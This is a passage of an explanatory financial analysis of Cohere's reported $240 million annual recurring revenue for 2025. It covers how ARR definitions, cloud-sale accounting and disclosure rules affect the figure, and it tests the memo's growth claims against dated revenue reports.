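# Cohere's $240 million in annual recurring revenue for 2025: what the figure means and how to check it

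## Cohere and the February 2026 investor memo

Cohere is a Canadian company that develops large language models, AI systems that learn to read and write from very large amounts of text, and sells them to businesses and governments. Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded it in Toronto in 2019. All three had worked at Google. Gomez was the youngest of the eight people who wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models (Goldman, *Meet Cohere, Canada’s AI ‘underdog’ that could soon be worth $5 billion*, 2024). The company now has a second headquarters in San Francisco. Futurum Group's *Cohere Acquires Aleph Alpha* reported that it had 450 employees in seven offices in the spring of 2026.

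Cohere is privately held and does not publish full accounts. What outsiders know about its sales comes from leaked documents, unnamed sources and the occasional number that the company volunteers. The best known of these numbers dates from 13 February 2026, when the American business news channel CNBC reported on a memo in which Cohere told its investors that it had reached roughly $240 million in annual recurring revenue in 2025. (Amounts are in US dollars; C$ marks Canadian ones.)

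### What Cohere sells

Cohere's core product is Command, a family of models that write, summarise and answer questions. Two other kinds of model, Embed and Rerank, help Command find the right material. Embed turns a passage of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a computer can match passages about the same thing even if they share no words. Rerank sorts search results by relevance. A bank could build an assistant that answers from its own policy manuals by using Embed and Rerank to find the right pages and Command to write the answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Hemmadi explained in *Canadian AI hopeful Cohere raising money at US$5B valuation* (2024) that this method appeals to companies because they get answers from their current internal documents without feeding those documents into a shared model where competitors might get at them.

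North is the product for people who don't write code. It connects to a company's documents and office software, and employees use ordinary language to describe the agent they want. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. The cloud provider CoreWeave took 90 days to connect an early version of North to its customer support, where North collects details from customers, looks up technical documents and helps pass problems on to engineers, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *拟融资334亿！英伟达投的大模型独角兽又融资，冲击加拿大史上最大单轮融资纪录* (2026).

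Cohere's products are sold in several ways, which differ mainly in who pays for the computers. On Cohere's own service, a developer sends requests over the internet and pays by the token, a word or piece of a word. Cohere supplies the computing and has to recover its cost in the price. The big cloud platforms also offer Cohere's models, and by April 2024 these included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In a private deployment, the customer runs the models on its own hardware or in a cloud environment reserved for it, and pays Cohere a fee on top of the computing costs. Cohere also lists Model Vault, a dedicated platform for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests.

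Gomez has long presented private deployment as the company's financial advantage. He told Goldman in 2024 that it brings "much higher margins for us, because we're not paying for that compute", though Cohere would not give her any numbers. Reuters' *AI firm Cohere doubles annualized revenue to $100 million on enterprise focus* (2025) reports that the company centred its strategy on this approach in the third quarter of 2024, targeting banks, hospitals and governments. Private deployment works only if the models are small enough, since few customers own a large cluster of AI chips. Cohere released Command A+ openly in May 2026, and a compressed version runs on two Nvidia H100 processors, 智东西 reported.

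### What CNBC reported

The memo uses many accounting terms, some of which are easy to confuse. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of a company's recurring sales at one moment. Recognised revenue is the sales that a company counts in a given period under accounting rules, as in audited accounts. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of delivering what the company sold (computing, hosting, support), but not the cost of research, model training, sales staff or administration. News reports on Cohere also use "annualized revenue" or "run rate", which usually means a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve.

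In its February 2026 memo, Cohere reported ARR of roughly $240 million, against a target of $200 million. It said it grew more than 50% from one quarter to the next throughout 2025. Gross margins averaged around 70% over the year, up 25 basis points from 2024. That is a quarter of a percentage point, so the margin was practically unchanged.

The other passages CNBC quoted argue for Cohere's business model. Cohere told investors that its "capital-efficient model" sets it apart from its rivals. The company earns most of its revenue from software, and it avoids heavy infrastructure costs because customers run the models through managed cloud services or on their own machines. The company wrote that this leaves it free to spend "more aggressively" on winning customers and on research. It also said that it adds computing power in proportion to customer demand and so remains "insulated from the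 speculative excesses surrounding the broader AI market". This last claim is about how Cohere would fare in a downturn, so no result from 2025 could confirm it.

Cohere announced that in 2026 it would keep expanding in Europe and build out North, and it anticipated another year of "rapid growth". Both plans went ahead. Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) reported for Reuters that Cohere agreed in April 2026 to buy the German AI company Aleph Alpha for an undisclosed price. They also reported that Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl and was a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, promised to put $600 million into Cohere's next funding round. Cohere (2026) announced the first close of that round on 29 October, with a target of C$7 billion. Earlier that month it had released North 2, which has a memory that carries over between sessions.

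CNBC's February report is vaguer than the headlines it produced. CNBC wrote that Cohere "hit" $240 million "last year", without giving a date. The company had announced $150 million in annualized revenue on 20 October 2025, in Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere to Offer Secondary Sale of Employee Shares* (2025), so it presumably reached $240 million in the last weeks of the year, and the natural reading is a year-end figure. CNBC also reported growth of more than 50% a quarter without specifying what grew. Hemmadi (2026), in *Cohere tells investors its revenues have hit US$240M rate*, took it to mean sales, while Bellan (2026), in *Cohere’s $240M year sets stage for IPO*, applied it to ARR. CNBC's report contains no figures for recognised revenue, losses, cash or the number of customers.

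### How far the source can carry the claim

CNBC saw the memo and quoted from it. Cohere declined to comment on the numbers, according to the Canadian technology news site BetaKit in *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR*. Several other outlets reported the $240 million figure within a day or so, but BetaKit, Hemmadi and Bellan all credit CNBC for it, so the additional coverage doesn't independently confirm it.

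That sighting of the memo is good evidence of what Cohere told its investors, but weaker evidence that the number is right. Cohere seems unlikely to have invented the figure, because a company that gives its shareholders false figures risks a fraud claim. But companies have a good deal of freedom in deciding which contracts count as recurring, and an investor memo, unlike audited accounts, has no outside accountant vouching for that choice.

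The memo's timing also matters, because Cohere's revenue figures have tended to surface when shares were for sale. The technology news site The Information got the first widely reported figure, a $13 million annual pace at the end of 2023, from someone who had seen a fundraising pitch. The $150 million figure of October 2025 came out with an offer to let employees sell their stock. That same month Gomez said he hoped to take Cohere public "soon", in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rival Cohere Looking to IPO ‘Soon,’ CEO Gomez Says* (2025), and he was aiming for profitability by 2029. This doesn't make the numbers false, but a company chooses when to volunteer a figure and will tend to do so when the figure looks good.

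Some of Cohere's accounts are public in the German parliament's lobby register, which organisations must join if they lobby the parliament. Cohere registered in December 2025. Its entry includes one page of accounts, *Consolidated Balance Sheets*, covering the end of 2023 and the end of 2024. Over that year the accumulated deficit, which is roughly the sum of all losses to date, rose from $234.6 million to $653.9 million. The page does not show sales, because a balance sheet lists only what a company owns and owes on one day. It is numbered 4 and refers to accompanying notes, so a fuller set of accounts evidently exists, but Cohere did not attach the statement that would show sales. When Cohere last updated the entry, on 21 July 2026, it gave 2025 as the financial year for its lobbying costs, but the accounts on file were still those for 2024 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*,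 2026), so the entry can neither confirm nor contradict the memo.

### The $200 million target

The target first appeared publicly in late July 2025, when The Information reported that Cohere was projecting a $200 million revenue pace to investors. According to Hemmadi's (2025) summary in *Cohere projects over US$200M in annualized revenue by year-end*, the company had given the figure while trying to raise up to $500 million at a valuation of $6.3 billion, and two existing Canadian backers, Inovia Capital and Radical Ventures, were in talks to invest again. The following month Cohere announced that it had raised the $500 million at a valuation of $6.8 billion, in a round led by those two firms. Cohere may have had an older internal target, but the one on record comes from a pitch to investors, and those who bought shares after hearing it were presumably among the recipients of the February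 memo.

Cohere projected $200 million when 2025 was more than half over, so beating the target is less impressive than it sounds. In May, Reuters had already reported that annualized revenue had passed $100 million, citing one unnamed person, and that it had doubled since the start of the year, citing the company. To reach $200 million by December, Cohere needed to double it again in about seven months, after doing so in under five. Beating the target by about a fifth is still an achievement. But the projection was for "annualized revenue", and the memo gives "annual recurring revenue". If Cohere calculates those differently, the target and the result are not directly comparable.

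Cohere missed an earlier forecast by a wide margin. In a 2023 pitch deck, it told investors to expect $444.3 million in annualized revenue by December 2024, according to BetaKit's *Cohere revenue reports paint mixed picture of growth*, which relayed a report in The Information. The actual pace in February 2025 was $70 million, or less than $6 million a month, which The Information called a shortfall of 85%. Victor and Mascarenhas, *Cohere Boosts Revenue Pace to $70 Million on Overseas Growth*, had already presented the $70 million figure as good news. It was reported as a shortfall only after reporters could compare it with the 2023 deck.

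Cohere attributed the delay to slow customers. Its head of communications, Josh Gartner, said that the growth the company had foreseen was now arriving, "albeit slightly later than originally expected". A year earlier, Gomez had similarly told Goldman that businesses had spent 2023 on small experiments and were only starting to put AI into everyday use. The Information blamed the company, citing it as a prime example of AI developers that had fallen behind because they "didn't focus on selling revenue-generating applications fast enough". Both accounts can be partly true, but Cohere's conduct fits the second rather well. In the second half of 2024 it reorganised its business around private deployments, and it later built North, the sort of application that The Information had found missing.

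While raising money in March 2024, Cohere told investors that it had more than $300 million in potential contracts that could close within the year, Hemmadi reported at the time. Its annualized revenue was then $22 million. A list of potential contracts is less firm than a forecast, because it includes deals that will never happen and the value of a single deal may cover several years. It is not known how many of these contracts closed. Cohere's annualized revenue was only $70 million the following February, so it cannot have signed and started billing anything close to $300 million a year.

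Before the memo, Cohere had missed one forecast, made at least a year ahead, by a factor of about six. The deals on its list of hoped-for business mostly had not turned into revenue a year later. Cohere says it beat another projection, made five months ahead. This record suggests that the company can predict its next few months of sales reasonably well, but gives much less reason to trust its longer-term forecasts. For 2026, CNBC quoted only the memo's phrase about rapid growth and no number.

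### How ARR turned into "annual revenue"

CNBC used the full term, annual recurring revenue, and some later coverage was just as careful. Hemmadi's headline has revenues hitting a "rate" of $240 million, and Futurum Group also used ARR. Other outlets were soon less precise. Bellan's TechCrunch article had ARR in the text but "Cohere's $240M year" at the top. The Korean technology site Digital Today dropped the qualifier and wrote that Cohere had surpassed $240 million "in annual revenue".

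Reference pages often repeat this mistake because their summary boxes tend to have a field for revenue but none for ARR. The research firm Sacra's company profile, *Cohere*, lists "Revenue $240.00M 2025" in its box, though the text below correctly calls the figure ARR. The text also describes it as Sacra's own estimate, although it matches the memo's figure exactly. In March 2026, the box in Wikipedia's article *Cohere* still listed the previous figure, October's annualized $150 million, under "Revenue".

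The missed forecast of 2023 went through a similar change. BetaKit described it as an annualized rate that Cohere expected to reach by December 2024, while The Logic's *Cohere misses revenue forecast as adoption lags expectations* described it as $450 million "in sales in 2024". A fast-growing company that sells $450 million over a whole year will finish that year at a much higher annualized rate, so The Logic's version makes Cohere's forecast more ambitious.

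Cohere's actual sales for 2025 must have been well below $240 million, so treating the annual rate as the year's sales overstates them considerably. A rate of $240 million a year is $20 million a month, and Cohere would have had to average that much all year to sell $240 million. By The Information's account, it was taking in less than $6 million a month in February 2025, and the $150 million annual rate it announced in October is $12.5 million a month.

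## Find out what the $240 million counts

To judge how far below $240 million those sales were, it helps to know what Cohere counted. Neither US accounting rules (GAAP) nor international ones (IFRS) define annual recurring revenue, so each company writes its own definition. Companies usually scale recent revenue up to a year, but the investment platform Augment warns in *Anthropic's S-1* that some scale up recent bookings (orders customers have signed) instead.

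CNBC quoted no definition of ARR from Cohere's memo, and Cohere has not published one. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the figure includes contracts that haven't started, pay-per-token usage, pilots or installation work, or how Cohere treats multi-year contracts. What Cohere sells gives some hints about which of these choices matter most.

### Choices that move the figure

Suppose a bank signs a three-year contract with Cohere for North in December 2025 and its staff start using it in April 2026. The bank will pay $3 million a year, plus $1 million once for installation. The contract adds $3 million to ARR at the end of 2025 if Cohere counts contracts from signature, but nothing until April if Cohere waits until the customer starts using North. Both practices are common, and careful companies call the first figure "contracted ARR" to distinguish it from the second.

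Whether Cohere counts signed contracts or only live ones matters more than it would for a company whose customers can start immediately, because Cohere's products can take months to set up, as North did at CoreWeave. Cohere's published figure rose from $150 million to $240 million in roughly the last ten weeks of 2025. If Cohere counts signed contracts, much of that increase could have come from customers who were not yet using the product at the end of the year. If it counts only live ones, it presumably signed many of those deals by early autumn.

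Under accounting rules, listed companies report their "remaining performance obligations", the sales under contract that they have yet to deliver. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about $10.8 billion of these in June 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Cohere has not published this figure, so outsiders can't tell how much of its ARR came from contracts that had not yet started.

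A developer who pays Cohere by the token has no yearly fee to count, so Cohere can include that customer in ARR only by scaling up a recent bill. If an insurer runs twenty years of old claims through Embed once, in December, multiplying that month's bill by twelve counts the same job twelve times. Using an unusually quiet month would make the figure too low. A stricter company would leave out metered usage, or count only the minimum that each customer has promised to spend, and would report a lower ARR.

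Usage-based revenue is "recurring" only in a loose sense, at best. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, and Kahn reports that its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. The analyst Rolfes, in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Cohere is probably less exposed to this risk. According to Sacra, about 85% of Cohere's revenue comes from private deployments. If the same share holds for ARR, about $36 million of the $240 million comes from everything else. Private deployments could have metered fees too, but Cohere hasn't disclosed how it charges for them.

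Pilots are short trials that customers often pay for. If the bank had started with a three-month trial for $150,000, Cohere could multiply that by four and add $600,000 to ARR, although the bank had promised nothing beyond the three months. Leaving pilots out until they turn into full contracts gives a lower and safer figure. Cohere doesn't publish how many of its customers are on trial. Pilots may have made up a larger share of its ARR in earlier years, when most businesses were still experimenting, than in 2025.

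Installation is one-off work, so it shouldn't count toward ARR, but it can be included by accident. The bank's whole contract is worth $10 million, and dividing that by three years gives $3.33 million a year, which includes a third of the installation fee. The error is larger if Cohere bills the $1 million installation fee in December and multiplies that month's sales by twelve, which adds $12 million to the annual rate. Software brings in most of Cohere's revenue, which limits the problem, but some revenue could still come from paid services. Cohere hasn't disclosed how large those services are or where it counts them.

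Multi-year contracts can also be counted in different ways when the price changes over time. Suppose the bank plans to give North to more staff each year, so it agrees to pay $1 million in the first year, $3 million in the second and $5 million in the third. Cohere could count this contract as $1 million, the average of $3 million, or the $5 million the bank will eventually pay. The first is closest to what "recurring revenue at one moment" should mean. Sacra says several of Cohere's large customers have signed multi-year contracts, so this choice could affect the $240 million figure, but neither Sacra nor Cohere gives the terms.

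A looser definition of ARR nearly always gives a higher number, so two honest companies with identical customers could report quite different figures. This isn't evidence that Cohere chose a looser definition. For Cohere, the choice between counting signed contracts and counting live ones probably makes the largest difference.

### Sales through cloud platforms

Customers can also buy Cohere's models through a cloud platform, which keeps part of the price. If a customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $20, the model company records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense under gross reporting. Under net reporting, it records $80 of revenue and the same profit.

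Companies must follow accounting rules on whether to report revenue gross or net. The "principal" in a sale reports gross, and an "agent", who only arranges the sale for someone else, reports net. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, explained in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* that the distinction depends largely on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. She added that two companies with the same business model can reach different answers.

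Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, account for such sales differently. Anthropic regards itself as the principal and reports the full price of what it sells through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal in sales through Microsoft's cloud and counts only its own share. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) reports that when a customer buys $1 worth of tokens through a cloud partner, OpenAI records about 20 cents and Anthropic records the whole dollar.

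In September 2026, this difference led to a $20 billion misunderstanding about OpenAI's revenue. Several news outlets reported that its annualized revenue had reached $70 billion, based on information the company had given investors. On 8 October, Mills (2026) put the figure at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reported that the Financial Times had seen investor documents with a figure close to $50 billion for the end of September. Sources told Mills that the higher figure was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue because investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's.

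Patience's ratio gives a rough estimate of the split. If OpenAI keeps 20 cents of each dollar that customers spend through these partners, the missing $20 billion is the other 80 cents, so those customers were spending about $25 billion a year. OpenAI's method counts $5 billion of that, which, with $45 billion of other sales, makes a total of $50 billion. Counting the full $25 billion makes the total $70 billion. The split is only an inference, but it shows how a company could give investors two figures, one 40% higher than the other, without either being false.

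The effect on Anthropic is much smaller. A person familiar with its finances told Axios that switching to net reporting would lower its revenue by about 6% to 10%. Anthropic presumably gives up a smaller share of each sale than OpenAI does, or makes fewer of its sales through partners. How much a gross figure would shrink therefore depends on how much the company sells through partners and how much the partners keep.

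Cohere hasn't disclosed how much of its revenue comes through cloud platforms, what share the platforms keep, or whether it reports that revenue before their cut (gross) or after it (net). If the roughly $36 million outside private deployments all came through cloud platforms and Cohere reported it gross, switching to net would lower the $240 million by about $7 million at a 20% cut, or by $29 million (12%) at an 80% cut. The actual reduction could be larger, because customers can also pay for private deployments through a cloud provider, or much smaller, because many developers buy directly from Cohere. If Cohere already reports net, its figure is somewhat lower than it would be under Anthropic's method.

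The choice can also affect gross margin. Patience reports that Anthropic lists the cloud platforms' cut under sales and marketing, so the cut isn't part of the cost of revenue. On a $100 sale with $30 of computing costs and a $20 cut for the platform, Anthropic's method gives a gross margin of 70%. Net reporting gives a gross profit of $50 on $80 of revenue, or 62.5%.

### An estimate of Cohere's sales in 2025

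Cohere has not published its recognised revenue for 2025, but five figures for its annualised revenue make an estimate possible: about $62 million at the end of 2024 (Sacra's estimate), $70 million in February, $100 million in May, $150 million on 20 October and $240 million at the end of the year. The simplest assumption is that annualised revenue rose in a straight line from each figure to the next. The revenue for each period is then the average of its starting and ending figures, multiplied by the period's share of the year. For the first 45 days, for example, the average is $66 million a year, and 45/365 of that is about $8 million.

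| Stretch of 2025 | Days | Annual pace, start to end | Average pace | Estimated sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to mid-February | 45 | $62m to $70m | $66m | $8m |
| Mid-February to mid-May | 89 | $70m to $100m | $85m | $21m |
| Mid-May to 20 October | 158 | $100m to $150m | $125m | $54m |
| 20 October to 31 December | 72 | $150m to $240m | $195m | $38m |
| Whole year | 364 | | | $121m |

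This estimate puts recognised revenue at roughly $120 million, half the headline figure. The mid-month dates used for February and May are guesses, but moving either by two weeks changes the total by less than $2 million.

The result depends little on the $240 million figure, because Cohere reached that pace so late in the year. The total would be about $113 million if the pace had stayed at $150 million from 20 October until New Year, and $130 million if it had jumped to $240 million the next day. The result depends mostly on the earlier figures, and three of the four come from unnamed sources or an outside estimate.

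The same straight lines give fourth-quarter sales of about $46 million, or about $185 million a year. If Cohere had annualized that full quarter instead of its pace at the very end of the year, its reported figure would have been about 23% lower and would have missed its $200 million target.

The method can be tested on Anthropic, which has since published accounts in its prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public. Its run-rate revenue was $1 billion in December 2024 and $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Patience. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* puts it at $4 billion in July 2025. Assuming run-rate revenue rose steadily between these dates, sales for 2025 come to $4.5 billion if the July figure is from the start of the month, or $4.2 billion if it is from the end. The recognised revenue was $4.585 billion, as Rijo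 (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, so the method's estimate was between 2% and 9% too low. Gross reporting doesn't distort the comparison, because the prospectus also records cloud sales at the full price, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Anthropic, First Read*.

The estimate is less accurate for the year before. Anthropic's run rate went from $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion in December, which averages about $540 million. Its recognised revenue was $386 million, so the estimate is 40% too high. Averaging the two figures assumes steady growth, but most of the growth came late in the year. An error that large is unlikely for Cohere because its series has three points between the first and last, though there is a long gap from May to October.

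Recognised revenue won't always be about half of ARR, because the share depends on how fast a company grows and when in the year the growth comes. A company that didn't grow would recognise revenue equal to its full ARR. Anthropic's recognised revenue for 2025 was 51% of its year-end run rate, almost the same share as in the estimate for Cohere, but for 2024 it was only 39%.

Anthropic's accounts don't help with one large uncertainty, which is how much revenue Cohere recognises upfront, because most of Anthropic's customers pay as they go. When a customer runs software on its own machines, accounting rules often require the seller to recognise the licence fee for the whole term as soon as the customer can use the software. If Cohere delivered a three-year licence worth $9 million in December 2025, it might have had to count most of the $9 million as revenue that month, while the contract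 added only $3 million to ARR. Sellers recognise revenue over time under other contracts, such as those with fees tied to usage or with continuous updates that the customer can't do without. If Cohere recognises the fees for many of its private deployments upfront, its recognised revenue was higher than $120 million, and those contracts will bring in correspondingly less in later years. One-off installation work would also raise recognised revenue above that figure if Cohere leaves such work out of ARR.

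Contracts that Cohere had signed but not yet started would instead lower revenue relative to ARR, since they can add to ARR months before they produce any revenue. $120 million is a reasonable central guess, but because so little is known about the contracts, the range around it is wider than the $113 million to $130 million from the arithmetic alone.

### What regulators require of listed companies

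A private company can publish its ARR without explaining how it defines the term, while a company with shares on a US exchange has less freedom to do so. On 30 January 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, issued guidance on performance metrics that companies publish alongside their accounts. WilmerHale's *SEC Provides Guidance on Disclosure of Key Performance Indicators and Metrics* (2020) explains that a company must first check whether existing rules already cover the metric. If the metric is a GAAP figure, or an adjusted version of one, the company must follow the rules for such figures in full.

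For other metrics, the SEC generally expects a company to give a clear definition that includes the method of calculation. It also expects the company to explain why the metric is useful to investors and how managers use it to run the business, according to Cooley PubCo (2020). The company should also consider whether investors need to know about any estimates or assumptions behind the number. KPMG's *SEC issues MD&A guidance on KPIs and metrics* (2020) adds that companies must maintain effective disclosure controls, the internal procedures meant to catch errors before publication.

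The SEC also wants a company that changes its method to consider disclosing the change and its effects. This would matter if Cohere went public, because its published figures went from "annualized revenue" in October 2025 to "annual recurring revenue" in February 2026. Cohere could say so if both terms refer to the same calculation, but if they don't, it might have to show how much of the $90 million increase came from the new definition.

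Canada has gone further by making its requirements legally binding. BD&P's *Canadian Securities Administrators formally adopt new rules for disclosure* reports that the Canadian Securities Administrators, the umbrella body for the provincial regulators, announced the adoption of National Instrument 52-112 in May 2021. Goodmans' *Canadian Securities Administrators Publish Final Rule for Disclosure* describes the rule as a much stronger tool for action against companies, boards and managers. The instrument sets requirements for several types of figures, including adjusted profits and "supplementary financial measures".

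ARR would most likely be a supplementary measure. A company that publishes one must label it accurately and, if the label isn't clear enough by itself, explain what goes into it. The regulators exempt some figures that a company can calculate from its accounts with simple arithmetic. One example is fourth-quarter revenue calculated by subtracting the first nine months from the full year, according to the policy document published by FCNB (2024), New Brunswick's financial regulator. ARR wouldn't qualify for that exemption if it included signed contracts that had yet to produce revenue, because no line in the accounts contains them.

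The Canadian rule may soon change. According to the law firm McMillan, the regulators opened a 90-day consultation in November 2025 on amendments that would widen the definition of a non-GAAP measure. They want to adapt the rule to IFRS 18, a new international standard on how companies present their accounts, which applies to financial years starting in 2027 or later.

Neither regulator checks whether a company has chosen a cautious definition of ARR. A company can count signed contracts and pilots, or annualize revenue from a busy December, as long as it explains its method and doesn't mislead investors. The requirement that listed companies also publish audited revenue protects investors more. If Cohere's audited revenue for 2025 was well under $110 million, the most likely explanation would be that the $240 million included a lot of business that hadn't started yet.

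## Check the growth claim against the dated figures

The memo's claim that growth exceeded 50% a quarter throughout 2025 is easier to test than the $240 million figure, because reports of Cohere's annualized revenue go back to the end of 2023. Each reported figure limits how fast the company could have grown before and after that date.

### The dated figures

*Cohere at $150M ARR*, Asplund's note for the research firm Sacra, includes several of these reports in a series from March 2024 to October 2025. BetaKit's *Aidan Gomez says Cohere could IPO “soon” as company holds secondary sale* also has the October figure. The table adds the memo and the reports that Asplund left out.

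| Date | Annual pace | Published by | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $13m | The Information, via Goldman | Someone who saw a fundraising pitch |
| March 2024 | $22m | Asplund | Press reports while Cohere was raising money |
| End of March 2024 | about $35m | Goldman | One person briefed on Cohere |
| End of 2024 | $62m | Sacra | Sacra's estimate |
| Early 2025 | $70m | The Information | Unnamed sources |
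| Mid-May 2025 | just over $100m | Reuters | One unnamed person |
| 20 October 2025 | $150m | BetaKit | Cohere |
| End of 2025 | about $240m | CNBC | Cohere's memo to investors |

Bloomberg called the $150 million "annualized revenue" and BetaKit called it ARR, so the different labels may not mean that Cohere changed its method between October and the memo. BetaKit also cited a source who said Cohere was on track for $200 million "in revenue this year". The source presumably meant the annual pace at the end of the year, because Cohere could have sold at most $120 million by 20 October.

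The two figures for March 2024, $22 million and $35 million, are hard to reconcile, and the lower one is probably more accurate. Gomez told Goldman that Cohere "grew over 60%" in the first ten weeks of that year, which would have taken it from $13 million to about $21 million, close to Asplund's $22 million. To reach $35 million by the end of the month, Cohere would have needed to grow almost another 60% in about three weeks. The Information also reported that the $70 million of early 2025 was more than triple the pace of the previous March, which is true of $22 million but not of $35 million.

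The figure for the end of 2024 matters most, because growth in 2025 is measured from it, and it is the only outside estimate in the table. Sacra doesn't explain how it arrived at $62 million, but its estimate is close to the $63 million you get at New Year by drawing a straight line between the two press reports, from $22 million in mid-March 2024 to $70 million in mid-February 2025.

Cohere's statement in May 2025 that its revenue pace had doubled since the start of the year suggests a lower starting figure. The Logic dated the doubling from December. If the pace had just passed $100 million in May, it was about $50 million in December. That is hard to reconcile with The Information's $70 million, because Cohere would have had to grow by 40% in the first six weeks of the year. A company with a few large contracts could do that. Alternatively, Cohere may have doubled from $62 million to $124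 million by May, and then taken five months to add the next $26 million.

Cohere's balance sheet allows a rough check of its annual sales pace at the end of 2024. Customers owed it $12.1 million then, 3.3 times as much as a year earlier. If the sales pace had grown in the same proportion from $13 million, it would have reached about $42 million. This is weak evidence, because one large customer paying a few weeks late would change the ratio. Customers owed a little over two months of sales if the pace was $62 million, and almost three if it was $50 million. Neither would be strange for a company that sells to banks and governments. But the check favours $50 million over $62 million, so it's worth testing the growth claim from both figures.

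### Four quarters at 50%

A company that grows by 50% in each of four quarters ends the year at 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 5.06, times its starting size. Dividing $240 million by 5.06 gives $47 million. If Cohere's ARR grew as fast as the memo seems to claim, it started 2025 at $47 million or less.

Starting from Sacra's figure of $62 million, ARR grew by a factor of 3.87 over the year, an average of 40% a quarter (the fourth root of 3.87 is 1.40). Starting from $50 million, the average was 48%. Growth of 50% a quarter from $62 million would have brought Cohere to $314 million by the end of the year, rather than $240 million.

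A lower figure for the end of 2024 makes Cohere's growth look faster in 2025 but slower in 2024. With $62 million, the company grew by 48% a quarter in 2024 and 40% in 2025. With $50 million, it grew by 40% a quarter in 2024 and 48% in 2025. Growth over both years together, from $13 million to $240 million, averaged 44% a quarter whichever figure is used.

The claim is nearly right as an average if Cohere started the year at about $50 million. But CNBC reported quarterly growth above 50% "throughout 2025", which suggests that every quarter passed that mark, and the dated figures make that very hard to believe. Cohere took just over five months to go from $100 million to $150 million, a rate of about 26% a quarter. It then grew by 60% in the last ten weeks of the year, the equivalent of 81% a quarter.

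The quarter from July to September is the clearest problem. ARR was above $100 million in mid-May if Reuters' source was right, and it was $150 million on 20 October if Cohere's October figure was current. Unless Cohere lost business in between, it began the quarter with at least $100 million and ended it with at most $150 million, so ARR grew by at most 50%. Reaching 50% would have required no growth in the six weeks before the quarter or the three weeks after it.

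Cohere's ARR grew from $100 million in mid-May to $240 million at the end of December, or about 42% a quarter. The October figure may have been out of date when Cohere gave it, which could explain the apparent shortfall over the summer but wouldn't change the growth rate for the whole period. For ARR to have grown by 50% a quarter, it would have had to be $86 million or less in mid-May. An error of that size is possible, since Reuters had only one source for the $100 million. But steady 50% growth to $240 million would also put ARR at about $174 million on 20 October, so the October figure would have to be wrong too.

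### What else could have grown by 50%

CNBC didn't specify what grew, so ARR may be the wrong figure to test. If it was recognised revenue, as Hemmadi's reading suggests, the straight-line estimate for 2025 gives quarterly revenue of roughly $18 million, $25 million, $33 million and $46 million, after about $14 million in the last quarter of 2024. Quarterly growth would then be about 26%, 41%, 31% and 41%, all below 50%.

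Recognised revenue could have grown faster than that if Cohere booked large licence fees upfront, since one big delivery can lift a quarter well above the trend. Audited accounts would show whether this happened. If quarterly revenue was $14 million at the end of 2024 and grew 50% each quarter, sales for 2025 would total about $170 million. If Cohere's annualised pace at the end of 2024 was only $50 million, the starting quarter was nearer $11.5 million and the total would be about $140 million. Upfront licence fees would look like an unlikely explanation if a prospectus showed 2025 sales of $120 million, and a table of quarterly results would confirm or rule it out.

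The claim fits the dated figures better if it refers to the ARR that Cohere added each quarter. ARR rose by $178 million in 2025 from Sacra's starting figure. If each quarter's addition was 50% larger than the one before, Cohere would have added about $22 million, $33 million, $49 million and $74 million, bringing ARR to about $84 million, $117 million, $166 million and $240 million at the end of each quarter.

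On this path, Cohere passes $100 million in mid-May, when Reuters reported that figure, and is at about $73 million in mid-February, close to The Information's $70 million. Only the October figure doesn't fit. Cohere would have reached $150 million around the end of August, seven weeks before it announced it. Perhaps it was quoting the last month for which it had closed its books. The match is suggestive but not proof, because the path assumes the start, the end and the 50%, which leaves only three figures to test it against. The path also requires that either the memo or CNBC left out an important qualifier.

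Cohere could also have meant bookings. These can include every year of a multi-year contract, so a shift towards longer contracts would make them grow faster than ARR. This can't be tested directly because Cohere's bookings aren't public, though the remaining performance obligations in a prospectus would help a little.

Finally, Cohere might have taken a simple average of four uneven quarterly growth rates, which gives a higher figure than the compound rate. A company that doubles in one quarter and doesn't grow in the next has an average rate of 50%, but two quarters of 50% growth would have made it 2.25 times as large, not twice. The difference is small for Cohere. Drawing straight lines between the dated figures gives quarterly ARR growth of 37%, 35%, 25% and 67%, for a simple average of 41% and a compound rate of 40%. Starting the year at $50 million raises the first quarter to 70% and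 the simple average to 49%. Cohere could just about claim 50% this way if it had started at $49 million.

Without Cohere's definition, we can't tell which of these explanations is right. For ARR growth in 2025, 40% to 48% a quarter is a safer estimate than the memo's "more than 50%". Even at those rates, ARR became four to five times as large in a year.

### Growth since the memo

Cohere's next growth figure came with its funding round in October 2026. According to Dina's *'Frontier fatalism'* (2026), the company said its ARR had grown by more than 165% in the year to the end of September. Cohere gave no dollar amount.

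A 165% rise means ARR was 2.65 times its level a year earlier. The nearest public figure for September 2025 is the $150 million Cohere announced three weeks after the month ended. Multiplying that by 2.65 gives about $400 million for September 2026. ARR would have to grow 66% in three quarters, or 18% a quarter, to reach that from $240 million at the end of 2025.

Each $10 million on the starting figure moves the answer by $26.5 million, so it matters what Cohere's ARR really was on 30 September 2025:

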